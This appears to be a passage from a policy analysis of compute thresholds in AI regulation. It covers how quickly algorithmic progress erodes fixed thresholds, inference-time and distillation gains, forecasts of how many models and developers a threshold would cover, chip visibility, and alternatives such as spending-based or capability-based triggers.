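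Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model and found a sixfold fall per year, with a range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall. The Epoch AI newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources with lower estimates of the rate, at about threefold or fourfold. One of them, *The Price of Progress* (2025), starts from the falling price of using open-weight models and removes the part due to cheaper hardware. Its estimate concerns the cost of running models, so it supports the training figure only indirectly.

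*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the higher estimates. It finds that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes in how developers design and scale models, both of which save more compute at larger scale. In its experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most savings work this way, small developers benefit less, and the compute they need falls more slowly than the industry average suggests. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so applying the result to models at least a million times larger is a guess.

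For a threshold tied to a fixed capability, the arithmetic is simple:

*new threshold = old threshold ÷ (yearly fall)^years*

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a threshold of 10^26 has to drop to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three to keep covering the same capability. If the EU's threshold of 10^25 matched a particular danger when negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, the equivalent in December 2026 would be about 3.7 × 10^23, which is less than the compute used to train the Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

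| Yearly fall in compute needs | Time until the threshold must be ten times lower |
|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 2.9 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 1 year |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

If a regulator keeps a compute threshold fixed, increasingly capable models will fall below it. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods add about 0.3 units of capability a year at constant compute. Over three years, that comes to 0.9 units, most of the capability gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

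Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise a threshold. Officials may learn that the models just above it are harmless, or society may get better at coping with the dangers. Falling costs also bring less wealthy developers above the threshold, which makes the rule more burdensome. Progress in methods can therefore justify raising the threshold as well as lowering it. Which reason matters more depends on whether the regulator worries more about missing dangerous models or about supervising too many harmless ones.

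### Capability from outside the main training run

In 2024, Heim and Koessler suggested leaving fine-tuning out of the compute count because it typically took only about 1 percent as much compute as the main training run, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. That advice is out of date because, since late 2024, developers have used large amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach models to reason at length before answering. Little public data exists on how much compute this takes.

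A regulator could measure the effect of each addition by testing the same model with and without it, then converting the difference into training compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 1.77 and its reasoning model o1 scores 2.28 at its highest setting. OpenAI has not said which model o1 was built on, but Epoch AI thinks it was probably at least as capable as GPT-4o. If it was GPT-4o, the gain of 0.51 units equals what about 21 times more training compute would have added, based on the average of the Llama families. The individual families give figures from 13 to 70 times. These figures are probably too high, because the base model may have been better than GPT-4o. Epoch AI lists another estimate of roughly tenfold for early reasoning models.

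Some of that gain comes when people use the model, after training has ended. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe three sources of capability outside the model itself:

- **More computing at the time of use.** DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
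- **Software built around the model.** Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown software flaw.
- **Restricted assets, such as classified data.** Other research suggests that a specialized data set can sometimes help as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute.

A developer cannot fully measure before release how much a model will gain from new tools and ways of using it, because customers keep inventing them. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest asking what a user with given resources could get the model to do in a given time, instead of what the model can do.

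Distillation adds to the problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher model's abilities with 3 percent of the compute. A developer that wants to stay under a threshold can shift effort into work that is not counted under the law.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes combining the two kinds of compute in one index:

*index = a × log(training compute) + b × log(compute at time of use)*

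Regulators would have to estimate the weights a (on training compute) and b (on compute at the time of use) from tests. If a were twice b, for example, a hundredfold increase in compute at the time of use would make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. The index is hard to use as a legal trigger, though, because customers often decide how long a model works on a problem, and they decide after the developer would have had to report.

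*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU Act, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary approach, and found that none of them imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* adds that a law can count the extra inference compute if developers use it mainly during training, for example to generate data, but that training thresholds become less useful if it goes mainly to serving customers.

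### Who is covered and what they pay

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 77 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028. For 10^26 operations, the forecast is 24 and 81. It assumes that AI compute grows about fourfold a year, that developers use 30 to 40 percent of it to train models they release, and that they divide that share between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. The forecast includes models sold only outside the EU, so it overstates the number in the EU. It leaves out companies that modify other companies' models.

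However, regulators supervise developers, and nobody appears to have published a forecast of how many developers a threshold would cover. Epoch AI's 33 models came from 12 companies, an average of 2.75 each. At that ratio, a threshold of 10^25 would cover about 28 developers now and 60 in two years, and a threshold of 10^26 would cover about 9 now and 29 in two years. The true numbers could be higher, since new entrants may build only one or two models each. Regulators could cheaply improve the estimate by asking cloud providers how many customers use enough chip time in a year to cross each possible threshold.

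The compliance cost per developer is the least documented of the seven measurements. Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold protects small developers, because only a well-funded company can afford a large training run. But they do not estimate what the duties cost, so it is unclear how much a given threshold protects small developers.

The example run of 3.1 × 10^25 operations takes 21.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $43 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. This figure is plausible, because Anthropic's chief executive said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.6 × 10^25 operations. If compliance cost $2 million per model, it would add 5 percent to the cost of the example run, but 14 percent to the cost of a $14 million run that barely exceeds 10^25 operations.

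The Commission could replace the invented $2 million with a real figure. The AI Act's duties for large models are already in force, so the Commission could ask each provider how many staff hours and how much outside testing its first model required, and how much less the next one took. Regulators need both numbers because a company with ten models can spread its fixed costs more widely than a company with one.

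### How much computing regulators can see

Public sources show who owns most AI chips but not where most of them are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (78 percent) to an owner. The data centers that Epoch AI has located hold only 15 percent of the chips. Governments may know more from intelligence agencies and tax or electricity records, but they have not published comparable figures.

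At 40 percent utilization, a site with 10,000 H100s would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations in 29 days, but satellites can usually spot a site that size. A site with 1,000 H100s would take under ten months and be much harder to spot. A developer could therefore exceed the threshold at a site that regulators might never notice, although a run of 10^26 operations would take the same site nearly eight years.

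Any count also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows at that rate, a year-old count would miss the chips installed since then, which make up about 60 percent of current capacity.

### When no threshold works

Regulators would have to measure two sizes of training run to adapt the two-bound test that Goodman and colleagues devised for supercomputers to AI. The lower bound is the largest run a developer could complete without regulators being able to detect it. The upper bound is the smallest run that produces the dangerous capability.

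The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose regulators can detect any site with more than 2,000 H100s, so a developer could secretly run that many for 180 days at 40 percent utilization. The lower bound on the threshold is then 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and it rises 1.4-fold a year as chips get faster. The dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, and that amount falls threefold a year.

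| Time | Lower bound | Upper bound | Valid thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 | Between the two |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | A narrow range |
| After two years | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | None |

The bounds cross after about 17 months. If compute needs fell tenfold a year, they would cross in less than ten months. The range may also become too narrow to be useful before the bounds cross. After one year, the upper bound is only 1.9 times the lower one, which is less than the average error in Epoch AI's estimates from test scores. Officials who relied on outside estimates could not tell which side of the range a model fell on, although developers' own figures might be accurate enough.

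Regulators can postpone the crossing by improving detection. If they could find any site with more than 200 chips, the lower bound would be a tenth as high and the bounds would cross after about three years. But *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if progress doesn't slow, compute-based governance will probably become infeasible eventually, for example if a single consumer chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

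This version of the test suits a ban or a licence, which developers have a strong reason to evade. A reporting duty can work below the detection limit, because most companies that sell models openly will comply. The lower bound then depends on how many developers the regulator can supervise. If an office can handle 30, then by the rough count above it could manage a threshold of 10^25 operations now but would need one of about 10^26 by the end of 2028. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today and compute needs fall threefold a year, developers will be able to reach it with about 1.1 × 10^25 by then. The office would have to hire staff, accept that it will miss dangerous models, or choose developers by something other than compute.

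### Compute as a proxy

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds, as governments use them, are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler respond that Hooker's essay misunderstands what thresholds are for. They think a threshold should only select which models officials examine, and the safeguards a developer needs should then depend on tests of those models. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, by Pistillo and colleagues, similarly treats the threshold as a regulatory trigger.

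Later work mostly supports this limited role. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised against using training compute alone and said it may work best as a cheap initial filter, if lawmakers use it at all. Goemans and colleagues want to keep rules based on the model's capabilities but expect those rules to achieve less as more capability comes from outside the model.

The newest evidence supports critics of compute thresholds more than defenders. Ho and colleagues confirm that more compute still raises capability when the method stays the same. However, the Epoch AI newsletter reports that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Heim and Koessler expected the link between a given threshold and a given risk to weaken gradually, leaving time for updates. If compute needs fell tenfold each year, a threshold would be badly out of date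 within a year.

A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models, and this error grows every year as models need less compute to reach the same capabilities. Defenders of thresholds say much less about it than about the burden of selecting harmless models.

Hooker proposes a threshold that moves automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* tested a related threshold, set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, so the regulator's workload would stay steady. But the threshold would move the wrong way for safety. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the threshold rises 16-fold in two years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the amount needed to train a dangerous model falls ninefold over the same period. A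 model trained with exactly the threshold amount at the start would then be far below the threshold, however dangerous it was.

To apply a relative threshold, someone also has to know where the frontier is. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described 10^26 operations as above the frontier in March 2025, but Grok-3, released a month earlier, had already exceeded that amount.

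### Company spending and tested capabilities

Regulators could cover companies instead of models, for example every developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year. The table compares this with the other two options.

| Basis | When officials know the figure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the developer's plans | Capability that comes from better methods, distillation or computing at the time of use |
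| Company spending | Every year, from audited accounts | A small company with a dangerous model |
| Tested capability | After at least part of the training | Dangers that nobody thought to test for |

A spending test would cover everything a company does, including the tools it builds around its models, so the company would gain nothing by moving work out of the main training run. Spending is also a better measure than revenue for a new developer, which may spend billions before it sells anything. But a large company may spend heavily on AI without building powerful models, and its accounts may not separate research on such models from the rest of its AI work.

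*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* called general company-level thresholds undesirable in the current AI industry. A few months later, California's legislature still combined its compute threshold with a revenue test. Requiring developers to exceed both limits puts fewer harmless developers under supervision than either test would alone, but it also misses a larger number of dangerous models. A law that applied when a developer exceeded either limit would have the opposite effect.

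Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, and Heim and Koessler agree that they are a better proxy than compute. But they are harder to carry out, and a weak result may only mean that the testers did not find the best way to use the model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a treaty to pause AI development, rejects capability tests as the main trigger because they do not reveal unknown dangers. It recommends using them to adjust the compute threshold over time.

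Each year, regulators could test a random sample of models trained with less compute than the threshold for the capabilities they fear. If any model had one, they would lower the threshold or look for another trigger for regulation that would have caught it. If they tested 30 models and found nothing, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in ten of the models below the threshold had a capability their tests could detect. They could test open-weight models without the developers' permission. For closed models they would need the cooperation of developers the threshold leaves unregulated, so the law would have to give regulators access to a few of those models.
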